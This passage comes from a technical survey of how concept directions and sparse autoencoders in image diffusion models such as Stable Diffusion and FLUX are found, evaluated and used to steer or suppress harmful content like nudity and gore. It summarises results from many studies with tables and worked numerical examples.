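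Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a collection of activations varies most, without needing labels. For faces, these included directions for pose, gender, age and smiling. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes. But apart from the smile, the method found no changes confined to one part of the face.

To find more local changes, the team used the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each input:

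J = ∂ε̂/∂h

The leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to h are the directions in which a small change to h alters the predicted noise most. Moving h along these directions opened or closed the eyes and raised the eyebrows. The directions are computed from a single image but had similar effects on others. A user can also restrict the calculation to one region of the output, such as the mouth, and search for directions that change only that region.

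Other unsupervised methods learn their directions. *NoiseCLR* (2023) does this for Stable Diffusion with contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to shift the bottleneck and another to identify the shift from the images before and after. It adds a third network to keep the images realistic, because without it the method turned every image into a fixed, meaningless pattern.

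Unsupervised searches can reveal associations that nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor way to find the direction for a specific harmful concept. They return directions for whatever varies most or is easiest to distinguish, which may not include nudity or gore. A person must then work out what each direction does.

### Learning a direction for safety

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, designed a method that starts from a chosen concept and needs no human labels. To find a direction for "female", they generated images from "a photo of a female face". They added noise to these images and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 predict it from the prompt "a photo of a face". The model's weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only a vector c, which they added to the bottleneck at every step:

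c* = argmin Σ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, "a photo of a face", c)‖²

The prompt no longer mentions gender, so c can lower the error by supplying the missing information. The team used 1,000 generated images and 10,000 training steps for each concept.

For safety, they learned a direction away from sexual content. They generated images from "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, which guides the model away from that concept. They then removed the negative prompt and trained the vector to make up for its absence. Learning a direction for sexual content and subtracting it worked less well, so the reversal that Kwon and colleagues saw with smiles may not apply to every concept.

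The final system added two vectors, one against sexual content and one against violence. The table shows the share of I2P images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged. ESD erases nudity by changing the model's weights.

| Method | All I2P prompts | Sexual | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 41% | 38% | 44% |
| With the two vectors | 27% | 22% | 30% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 20% | 15% | 21% |
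| Safe Latent Diffusion with the vectors | 16% | 9% | 16% |
| ESD | 32% | 18% | 41% |
| ESD with the vectors | 27% | 13% | 30% |

On their own, the vectors reduced the number of flagged images by about a third. They were more useful when added to other methods. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the share of images flagged for sexual prompts was close to the detectors' estimated false alarm rate. General image quality dropped slightly, with FID rising from 14.1 to 16.0 and the CLIP score falling from 31.3 to 31.0.

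### Reading a direction from a prompt

Training a vector for every concept takes time. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) instead records the bottleneck activation for each prompt and compares the activations directly. *Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) had found these activations noisy and inconsistent across denoising steps. Both papers therefore use an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion estimate the finished image in a single step, and record the bottleneck activation during that step. They compare prompts with the same random seed and average the differences over several seeds.

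*SCALEX* used this to study gender stereotypes. For each profession, it compared a neutral prompt with a female and a male version:

Δ = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral)

Here d is the cosine distance, which measures the difference in direction between two vectors. A positive Δ means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Δ was about 0 for teachers and 0.047 for pilots, and CLIP classified 58% of the teachers and under 2% of the pilots as female. A higher Δ didn't always go with a lower share of women, though. Doctors had a slightly higher Δ than chefs, but CLIP classified 45% of doctors as female, compared with 12% of chefs.

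The directions could also change images. Adding the activation for "a portrait of a woman" and subtracting that for "a portrait of a man" turned images of a king, a farmer and a scientist into images of women. The same approach could test whether an innocent prompt such as "japanese body" is closer to a nude version than to a clothed one. The main experiments, though, were about gender, hairstyles and food.

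### Storing a direction in the weights

An engineer can also represent a concept as a direction in the model's weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, did this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small addition to a weight matrix:

W = W₀ + α · BA

The original weights W₀ stay fixed, and B and A are two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank of 4 means storing 8,000 numbers instead of a million. After training, the user adjusts α to control the strength of the effect, and a negative value reverses the effect.

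At rank 1, the product BA has one output direction, b, and one input direction, a. The layer adds b with strength a · z, where z is the layer's input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. A slider can therefore respond differently to different images, unlike an ordinary concept direction.

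The training target for a slider is again a subtraction, this time between noise estimates:

target = ε̂(c) + η · Σₚ [ε̂(c₊, p) − ε̂(c₋, p)]

For an age slider, c could be "person", c₊ "old person" and c₋ "young person". The number η sets the strength. The terms p are attributes that should stay the same, such as race. Including each race in both prompts cancels much of the association between age and race, just as adding bloodless night scenes would correct the invented example.

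On SDXL, the age slider raised the match between the image and the intended edit by 3.93 CLIP points, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt. It also changed the rest of the picture less, with a perceptual distance from the original of 0.06 versus 0.15. Gandikota and colleagues found that training without the low-rank limit made edits less precise. Sliders can also learn from pairs of images, which helps when a concept is hard to describe in words. A later method, *FreeSliders* (2025), offers similar control without training.

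These tests measured editing. Gandikota and colleagues left the slider off for the early denoising steps to preserve the composition, which may not work when the goal is safety. A slider against nudity would probably have to act from the start, before the layout of the body is settled, and would then change more of the picture.

### Directions in diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck, so the engineer must choose which blocks to use and whether to use their text or image tokens. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) uses the text tokens that selected blocks of FLUX.1 output. Each block adds an update to the tokens it receives. *SHIFT* changes the sum, because changing only the update would leave the concept in the tokens the block received.

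They calculated a difference of means from 135 pairs of prompts for nudity, and from 20 pairs for each object. They kept a separate direction for each text position instead of averaging over the whole prompt. On I2P, NudeNet detected 105 exposed body parts in images from FLUX.1 schnell, a fast four-step version, down from 612. The best competing method left 342. FID hardly changed, rising from 31.6 to 31.9.

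The directions also worked in FLUX.1 dev, a slower version of the model. Directions from schnell lowered the count in dev from 605 to 156, and dev's own directions lowered it to 152. The advantage over other methods was smaller in dev, where UCE, a method that edits the model's weights, lowered the count to 173.

This is strong evidence that linear directions work in diffusion transformers, but *SHIFT* also changes the prompt's summary vector and uses a classifier to adjust the strength, so it doesn't test the difference of means alone. It was less effective for small objects. At the strongest setting, the share of images with glasses fell only from 93% to 52%.

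Meral and colleagues tested averaging more directly. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning, for example to draw written words correctly. They tried to reproduce each improvement by adding constant vectors to the original model's block outputs. Using the average differences between the two models' activations as these vectors recovered 12–79% of the improvement. Training the vectors so that the original model's output matched that of the improved model recovered 90–96%.

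For written words, averaging recovered only 22%. The trained vectors kept 96% of their effect after the team removed their component along the averaged direction, so the average had mostly missed the direction that produced the effect. These experiments improved models rather than blocking harm, but they show that a better constant vector may still exist when a difference of means fails.

Directions stored in weights also work in this newer design. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trained a small LoRA that switches the lights in a picture on or off, depending on the sign of its weight.

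Diffusion transformers may concentrate meaning in a small part of each vector. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) found that a few channels with very large activations carry most of the semantic information. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found similar concentration in the vectors that specify what to draw, and warns that such compact vectors may mix unrelated meanings. If many concepts share the same few channels, changing one concept could easily affect the others.

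### Entanglement, timing and broad concepts

Haas and colleagues measured how badly a direction can mix attributes. They applied their direction for glasses to generated faces and used CLIP to score the change in five attributes. They then tried to clean the direction by subtracting its overlap with each unwanted direction. For one unwanted direction d, the formula is:

v′ = v − (v · d / ‖d‖²) · d

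In the invented example, where d is (0, 1, 0) for darkness, this turns (4, 4, 0) back into (4, 0, 0).

| Effect of the glasses direction on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Before the correction, the direction changed age and gender about twice as much as glasses. Afterwards these side effects were much smaller, but the effect on hats grew. The correction requires the engineer to know which attributes are mixed into the direction. It may work poorly for nudity, because Bae and colleagues found that the same components of Stable Diffusion appear to represent both nudity and the human figure. Removing the overlap with "person" could remove much of the direction for nudity.

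A direction may also depend on the denoising step, though this seems to be a minor problem for steering. Konovalova and colleagues calculated their directions at the first step and reused them at every other step, which worked as well as using separate directions. Meral and colleagues got nearly the same improvement using one set of vectors for all steps as they did using separate sets for early and late steps.

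The evidence is less consistent for the activations themselves. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that the styles of different artists form separate clusters in h-space at every timestep tested, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that raw activations varied greatly between timesteps. Both can be true if the clusters all shift in the same way between timesteps and so stay separate. A detector based on h · v would then need a different threshold at each timestep. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports similar local structure across timesteps in models trained on aligned images, such as centred faces, but general image generators learn from much more varied pictures.

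Some harms are too broad for one direction to capture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmless image has the activation (0, 0), an explosion has (4, 0) and a knife wound has (0, 4). The average direction for violence is (2, 2). Subtracting it from the explosion's activation leaves (2, −2), which only halves the entry for explosions and pushes the entry for knife wounds below its value in a harmless image.

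Li and colleagues struggled to train a single vector for "safety", and their vector for "hate", which covers many kinds of image, damaged image quality more. *SHIFT* used a separate set of directions for each of the seven I2P categories and added them together. In FLUX.1 schnell, this reduced the share of images flagged by Q16 from 41% to 14%, but the engineer had to choose the categories in advance. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of directions at once from unlabelled activations.

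## Training a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The engineer doesn't have to choose the concepts in advance, so an SAE might learn separate features for explosions and knife wounds, which a single direction for violence would blend together.

### More concepts than dimensions

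An activation in the middle of Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 1,280 entries, so a layer there could represent only 1,280 concepts if each needed its own entry. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more by giving concepts directions that overlap slightly.

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) explains that a space of d dimensions has room for at least exp(dε²/8) directions of length 1 such that no two have a dot product larger than ε. For 1,280 dimensions and an ε of 0.3, the minimum is about 1.8 million directions.

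When one concept is present, it slightly changes the reading for every other concept whose direction overlaps with its own. These errors stay small only if few concepts are present at once. That is plausible for a patch of an image, since a patch of dog fur doesn't show most of the other things the model can draw. Superposition would also explain why a single entry often responds to several unrelated things.

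### Splitting one activation into features

The SAE's encoder gives every feature a score. The TopK rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the ReLU function does the same to any negative score that remains:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · (h − b) + b_enc))

The decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features:

ĥ = W_dec · s + b

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and s holds the strength of each feature. The offsets b and b_enc are learned along with the two matrices. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature.

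The invented activations in the previous section had three entries, which rose with blood, darkness and snow. Suppose an SAE has four features for these three entries, so some of its directions must overlap. To keep the arithmetic simple, the offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and k is 2. The table shows how this SAE processes the activation (5, 2, 0.5).

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK | Contribution |
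|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | (5, 0, 0) |
| Darkness | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2, 0) |
| Smoke | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Snow | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (5, 2, 0), which is close to the original but leaves out the small amount of snow. Smoke scored 1.6 only because its direction overlaps with those for darkness and snow, and TopK removed this false reading. An engineer can remove the blood by subtracting 5 × (1, 0, 0), which leaves the other two entries unchanged. In a real SAE, removing blood would also affect other concepts, because their directions would overlap with its own.

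Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · ‖e − ê‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is 0.25 in the example. The second term gives dead features, which no longer activate on any training example, a chance to become useful again. The SAE uses them to estimate the error e = h − ĥ left by the active features, and ê is that estimate. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) sets α to 1/32 and uses 256 dead features for the estimate.

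Older SAEs limit the number of active features by penalising their total strength, which makes training harder. The BatchTopK rule in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of activations, so a complicated patch can have more active features than a plain one. *RAIGen* (2026) uses Matryoshka SAEs, which train at several levels of sparsity at once, so the engineer doesn't have to settle on one k.

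### Which activations to use

The engineer first has to choose which block of the model to train the SAE on. SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched off each one in turn, looked at how the images changed, and trained SAEs on the four blocks with the greatest effect.

The best block may depend on the concept. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) passed photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt and trained a separate SAE on each of several layers. They checked whether the photographs that most strongly activated a feature belonged to the same class. Features from a layer in the expanding half of the U-Net were the most consistent for breeds of cat and dog, but features from the bottleneck were much more consistent for broader classes, such as ships and elephants.

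Simple classifiers also identified breeds more accurately from the later layer's activations (89%) than from the bottleneck's (70%). In a diffusion transformer, the middle blocks held the most information about breeds. If this pattern extends to harmful content, the bottleneck may be enough to detect a nude body, but recognising a particular person may require a later layer.

Surkov et al. and Tinaz et al. trained only on the update that a block adds to its input, which shows what that block contributes. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) and *D-Scope* (2026) used the sum of the input and the update, which also includes what earlier blocks added. The sum is therefore probably the better choice for suppressing a concept, and Konovalova et al. also changed the sum in FLUX.

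*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained a related network called a transcoder, which predicts the output of part of a block from its input. On FLUX.1 schnell, transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate. They also let the researchers trace how a feature in one block influences a feature in a later one, which isn't directly possible with an ordinary SAE.

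The engineer also has to decide whether to train one SAE for all denoising steps or separate SAEs for different steps. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of three steps. Each SAE suits its own step, but its features don't correspond to those of the others, so an engineer would have to identify the harmful features again for each step. A single SAE for all steps avoids this. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes SAeUron, a method for removing concepts, as training one SAE on activations from the whole denoising process. *TIDE* also uses one SAE for all steps, but supplies the timestep as an extra input.

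### Size, sparsity and dead features

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. The table shows how the score changed in one block of SDXL Turbo as Surkov and colleagues varied the number of features and k.

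| Features active at once (k) | 640 features in total | 5,120 features in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.0% | 67.8% |
| 10 | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| 20 | 69.9% | 78.8% |

Increasing k or the dictionary size improves the reconstruction. However, a larger k can make the features harder to interpret, and a larger dictionary takes more computation and gives the engineer more features to check. Surkov and colleagues used a k of 10 for much of their early analysis and 160 for their main benchmark.

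Dead features can take up most of a dictionary. Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it hadn't activated on the last 10 million training examples, and they found no dead features at the end of training. Shabalin and colleagues found that more than 99% of features died on FLUX.1 schnell, even with the extra loss term. Most of the variation in FLUX's activations lay along a few dozen directions, and the surviving features were concentrated there. Rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in all directions cut the share of dead features to less than 30%.

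The table below compares the main designs.

| Study | Model | Training activations | Features | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | Updates of four blocks, one-step generation | 5,120 | 10 to 160 |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Updates of three blocks, one SAE per step | 5,120 | 10 or 20 |
| Surkov and colleagues | FLUX.1 schnell | Updates of layer 18, one-step generation | 12,288 | 20 |
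| Shabalin and colleagues | FLUX.1 schnell | Mainly the sum after layer 18, one-step generation | 64,000 in the main test | 64 |
| *TIDE* | PixArt-α | 28 layers, many timesteps | Up to 73,728 | 5% of features |

### Features in SDXL

SDXL Turbo can make an image in one to four steps. Surkov and colleagues ran it for a single step on 1.5 million captions and recorded the updates of the four blocks. Each update is a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, so the SAE for each block had 384 million of them to learn from.

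The SAEs also worked outside their training setting. Their explained variance stayed high throughout SDXL Turbo's four-step process and the 20-step process of the original SDXL. The active features soon changed little from one step to the next. An engineer may therefore be able to save compute by training an SAE on a fast model and using it on the slower model from which the fast one was derived. These results don't show that features transfer between unrelated models.

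To steer an image, the team added a feature's decoder direction to the block's update at chosen positions. They didn't replace the update with the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction's errors would also have altered the image. When the model used guidance, adding a feature to both noise estimates made its effects cancel. Adding it to the estimate made with the prompt and subtracting it from the other worked best.

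The four blocks had different effects:

- The composition block, in the shrinking half of the U-Net, affected the whole scene, including the size and position of objects.
- The detail block, early in the expanding half, added local details such as buttons and collars.
- The style block, just after it, controlled colour, texture and lighting.
- The bottleneck block had subtle effects that the team found hard to describe.

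Features in the style block were also the most local. When the team strongly suppressed a feature there, pixels where it had been active changed nearly five times as much as pixels elsewhere. In the composition block, they changed only about 1.3 times as much. Suppressing a harmful feature in the composition block could therefore change much of the picture.

Surkov and colleagues tested whether the features had clear meanings. In the composition block, images that strongly activated the same feature had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for single neurons and 0.57 for random images. They then had GPT-4o describe each feature and generated images from the 100 captions closest to each description. On average, a feature activated somewhere in 60% of its images, compared with 6% for a random baseline. Poor descriptions may explain some of the misses, but a detector that relied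 on one feature might overlook many harmful images.

The team also built a benchmark, RIEBench, to test how well features change an image. Each test uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. Both images start from the same noise. A segmentation model outlines the two animals, and the researchers find the features most active inside the pig's outline and least active inside the bunny's. They add these features while the diffusion model generates the bunny and subtract the features most specific to the bunny.

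A good method makes the image match the new prompt while changing little else. The benchmark measures the match with the CLIP score and the amount of change with the perceptual distance from the original image. It has 296 examples in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour and style. Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with individual neurons and with activation steering, which transfers the whole update instead of selected features.

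For the same amount of change to the image, edits made with SAE features matched the new prompt better than both alternatives in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, the category closest to blocking harmful content, because the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Activation steering was also generally highly effective, and the SAE results approached it as the team transferred more features. The advantage of an SAE is therefore finer control, and the RIEBench results give little reason to expect it to remove objects more reliably.

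The style block supplied most of the features for edits to colour, material, background and style, and the detail block supplied most of those for the other categories of edit. The composition block contributed surprisingly few, given its strong effect when the team edited images by hand.

### Layout early, style midway

SDXL Turbo's short denoising process shows little about how concepts develop over a long one. Tinaz and colleagues studied that development in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 denoising steps. They recorded activations for 200,000 captions at the start, middle and end of the process, and trained separate SAEs for the bottleneck and for one block on each side of it.

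They then generated images from 40,000 other captions and used vision models to outline and name the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with that object. With these names, they could predict where each object in a new prompt would appear, using only the features active at a given step.

They tested the predictions on another 5,000 captions. At the first step, features from the bottleneck predicted the objects' positions with an intersection over union of about 0.26. The network computes the bottleneck's activations before it has removed any noise, and its estimate of the finished image at this step still shows nothing recognisable. The predictions improved until about the middle of the process and then levelled off.

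A score of 0.26 means the prediction is very rough. Marking the whole image as the object scored about 0.20 in the test of DAAM, although that test used different images. The predicted outlines in the published examples are more convincing than the score, since they put objects in roughly the right places.

Tinaz and colleagues then changed features in the bottleneck at different stages. They tested control over layout by trying to place ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a book, in a chosen quarter of the image. They tested control over style by adding features for cartoons, beach scenes and paintings to images from 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to the style increased at all.

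| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits counted as successful | Perceptual distance after style edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

By chance, an object would land in the correct quarter of the image 25% of the time. Compared with that rate, layout edits worked well only in the early stage. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture without adding the style, and late ones changed only fine texture, so their success rates of 69% and 78% overstate how well they worked.

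The layout comparison isn't entirely fair, because the early edits were ten times as strong as the middle-stage edits. They had to be stronger because information could bypass them through the U-Net's skip connections and the estimate made without the prompt. But the middle-stage edits already distorted the images, so strengthening them probably wouldn't have moved the objects cleanly.

This suggests that an intervention to block a nude body or a weapon should begin in the first steps. Intervening in the middle steps might still work for harm that lies in texture or colour, such as blood on clothing. The experiments didn't include any harmful concepts.

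The results also differ from those for SDXL Turbo, where Surkov and colleagues found one block for composition and another for style. Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout from all three of their blocks. In a fast model, the blocks may have to divide up some of the work that a slower model spreads over many steps.

### Features in diffusion transformers

Tinaz and colleagues expected a similar order in diffusion transformers. Mazur and colleagues found one in FLUX.1 schnell by using transcoders to trace what activated 20 image features at each of four steps. Text tokens accounted for 90% of the influence on these features at the first step and 5% at the last. Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text tokens still accounted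 for 36% of the influence at the last step.

Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on layer 18 of FLUX.1 schnell, using a million prompts. They chose this layer because its activations were larger than those of other layers and because changing it had a strong effect in all their tests. Adding features to the output of layer 18 and every later layer produced recognisable changes in four-step images from schnell and 25-step images from FLUX.1 dev. The evidence consists of example images, which show concepts being added rather than removed.

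Shabalin and colleagues had more limited success with the same layer. They used a Gemini model to describe each feature based on the images that activated it most, then judge whether the description fitted other images. SAE features scored better than single neurons, but no better than features from ITDA, a simpler method that uses stored activations as its directions and trains in minutes.

Steering worked only when the prompt was already related to the feature. Steering with an anime-style feature changed images generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person". Subtracting a feature could remove only small details. Steering at every step caused visible flaws, so the team did not steer during the last two of the seven steps.

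These results are discouraging for blocking harmful images, where subtraction has to remove whole objects. But FLUX may still have directions that could do this. Konovalova and colleagues greatly reduced nudity in the same model with simple averaged directions, but they changed the text tokens, while Shabalin and colleagues changed the image tokens at one layer. The text strongly influences the first steps, so the text tokens may be the better place to remove a concept.

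*TIDE* addresses the changes between steps. Before an activation x enters the SAE, the method adjusts it with values that depend on the timestep:

x′ = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The team trained an SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, using 80,000 pairs of prompts and images. The features included parts of objects, such as beaks, and spatial properties, such as shadow and distance. Adding the timestep reduced the average squared error on new data from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but the cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions rose only from 0.962 to 0.964. *CASL* (2026) also reports a slight improvement for a U-Net's bottleneck.

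The timestep matters more for text tokens. Mazur and colleagues found that transcoders without it made twice the error on FLUX's text tokens, or needed several times as many active features. Including the timestep is sensible for a diffusion transformer, but better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better editing. *TIDE* reports erasing an ornate style and making a person look older, but acknowledges that SAE-based editing still struggles with complex scenes.

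### What good reconstruction doesn't prove

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the concepts that the model uses. The FLUX dictionary in which more than 99% of features were dead still explained over 60% of the variance. Good SAEs can also contain meaningless features. Tinaz and colleagues found some that activated only at a corner or edge of the image, regardless of its content. They suspect that these features helped reduce the SAE's error when it couldn't find k meaningful ones.

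Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this directly on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. That share of variance is within the range for SDXL Turbo and higher than for most of the SAEs that Tinaz and colleagues trained.

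The researchers also compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed the directions or the pattern of active features at random. On real activations, the random versions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A convincing description or a successful edit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Surkov and colleagues compared their features with neurons and activation steering, but not with an SAE that had random directions.

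*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that two SAEs may perform equally well and still learn different features. So an engineer who retrains an SAE can't assume that the old list of harmful features still applies.

Explained variance is an especially poor guide to rare concepts. Suppose one activation in 10,000 comes from a gory image and all activations vary by about the same amount. An SAE that failed completely on gore would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of explained variance. The SAEs for SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion 1.4 were trained using general image captions, which may describe few harmful scenes. An engineer has to test an SAE on gory images and similar harmless ones to find out whether it has a usable feature for gore.

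## Choosing the features that stand for a harmful concept

The features of an SAE have no names, so an engineer who wants to block gore may have to search about 20,000 of them, of which perhaps only a few, or none, represent gore. The engineer could have a model describe every feature, as Surkov and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and then look through the descriptions. For a single concept, it is quicker to start from the concept and search for its features.

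### Scoring features by their share of the activation

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, introduced a score that several later methods reuse. They generated images with and without a concept and recorded how strongly each feature activated. The score of feature i for concept c is:

score(i) = μᵢ(c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(c) − μᵢ(not c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(not c)

Here μᵢ(c) is the feature's average activation on images of the concept, and each sum runs over all features. The score is the feature's share of total activation on images of the concept, minus its share on other images. The following example uses three features and invented numbers.

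| Feature | Average on gory images | Share | Average on other images | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 4 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Red surfaces | 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| People | 3 | 0.30 | 2.8 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

The blood feature is the clear choice. Subtracting the averages would have given the red-surface feature a score of 2 and the blood feature 3.8, which makes red surfaces look much more relevant than they are. Using shares avoids this by correcting for the higher total activation on the gory images.

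The result still depends on the comparison images. If none of them had contained anything red, the feature for red surfaces would have scored 0.30 and the feature for blood 0.33, and an engineer might have suppressed both.

Cywiński and Deja calculated the scores separately for each denoising step, using 80 prompts for each object in UnlearnCanvas and 20 for each style. Most features scored close to zero. To check the selected features, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the five most similar examples. They gave it activations from the estimate made without the prompt, so that it couldn't pick up the object's name from the text. With an average of only 1.9 features per object, the classifier recognised the objects accurately at most denoising steps.

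The same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing. And as with any probe, accurate recognition doesn't prove that the model uses the selected features to draw the objects. *D-Scope* tested this more directly, using the same kind of score to choose one feature for each of ten styles in SANA-Sprint, a fast diffusion transformer. Suppressing the feature chosen for Mosaic removed that style from every test image, but suppressing the one chosen for Neon Lines removed that style from only 2.5% of them.

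### Searching with a text query

SAeUron needs a new set of images for every concept. *D-Scope* mainly uses a different method, which builds one index of features and then searches it with words:

1. The diffusion model generates 10,000 images from ordinary captions, and the researchers record where each feature is most active.
2. For each feature, they keep the 64 patches with the strongest activations, taking no more than one from any image. They leave out features that activated in fewer than 64 images.
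3. SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text, turns each patch into a vector. The average of these vectors, weighted by activation, represents the feature.
4. SigLIP 2 also turns the engineer's query into a vector, and the search returns the feature whose average is closest to it.

A query such as "red dress" may return a feature for dresses in general, so the researchers also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" to emphasise the colour. The engineer can check what the feature responds to by looking at the 64 patches.

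The team tested the method on 100 changes, such as turning a wooden chair into a metal one or opening a closed umbrella, in ten contexts each (1,000 cases). They added the retrieved feature's decoder direction inside the object's outline and used SigLIP 2 to measure how much better that region matched the query.

For comparison, they built a reference direction for each case by taking the difference between the object's average activations in two images, one generated from the original prompt and one from a prompt describing the desired result. With the best SAE, a single retrieved feature achieved 86% of the reference direction's gain in both SANA-Sprint and the slower SANA model, and 78% in Nitro-1-PixArt, another fast diffusion transformer. The averages across all 15 SAEs tested on each model were 79% for SANA-Sprint, 82% for SANA and 69% for Nitro-1-PixArt.

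These figures show that one feature can produce much of the effect of a direction made for a specific image. But the researchers tried ten strengths in each case and kept the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score. They had also used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, so a different scoring model might have given less favourable results. All the cases changed an attribute of an object already in the picture, so they don't show whether the method finds features that can remove harmful content.

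The index could also miss rare harms because it includes only features that activate in at least 0.64% of the images, and ordinary captions may produce gore less often than that. An engineer could add gory prompts to the 10,000 captions, but would then lose some of the convenience of a general index.

### Why good reconstruction didn't help

*D-Scope* trained 150 SAEs to see which ones give a useful index. They covered two models, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. The table shows one type of SAE at different layers of Nitro-1-PixArt. The last column gives the share of sampled features that activated in at least 64 of 1,000 images.

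| Layer | Explained variance | Features in use during training | Features active in enough images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.97% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| 14 | 97.3% | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 26 | 94.5% | 100% | 99.5% |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had almost no features that a search could find. A small part of its dictionary is probably enough to reconstruct activations that vary in only a few ways, as with the FLUX dictionary in which most features were dead.

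Having more features to choose from didn't guarantee better steering either. The three SAEs with the smallest indexes performed worst in every setting. Among the other 12, a larger index tended to go with better results in the two SANA models and worse results in Nitro-1-PixArt. A better match with the query also didn't always leave the rest of the picture more intact. The researchers suggest this is because the patches show what activates a feature, whereas the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the image, and the two can differ. An engineer therefore has to test a retrieved feature by changing it and looking at the images.

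### A cheaper search

Such tests can take a lot of computation. SAeUron generates and classifies images for many combinations of the number of features and intervention strength. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, avoids this by working with stored activations from SDXL Turbo.

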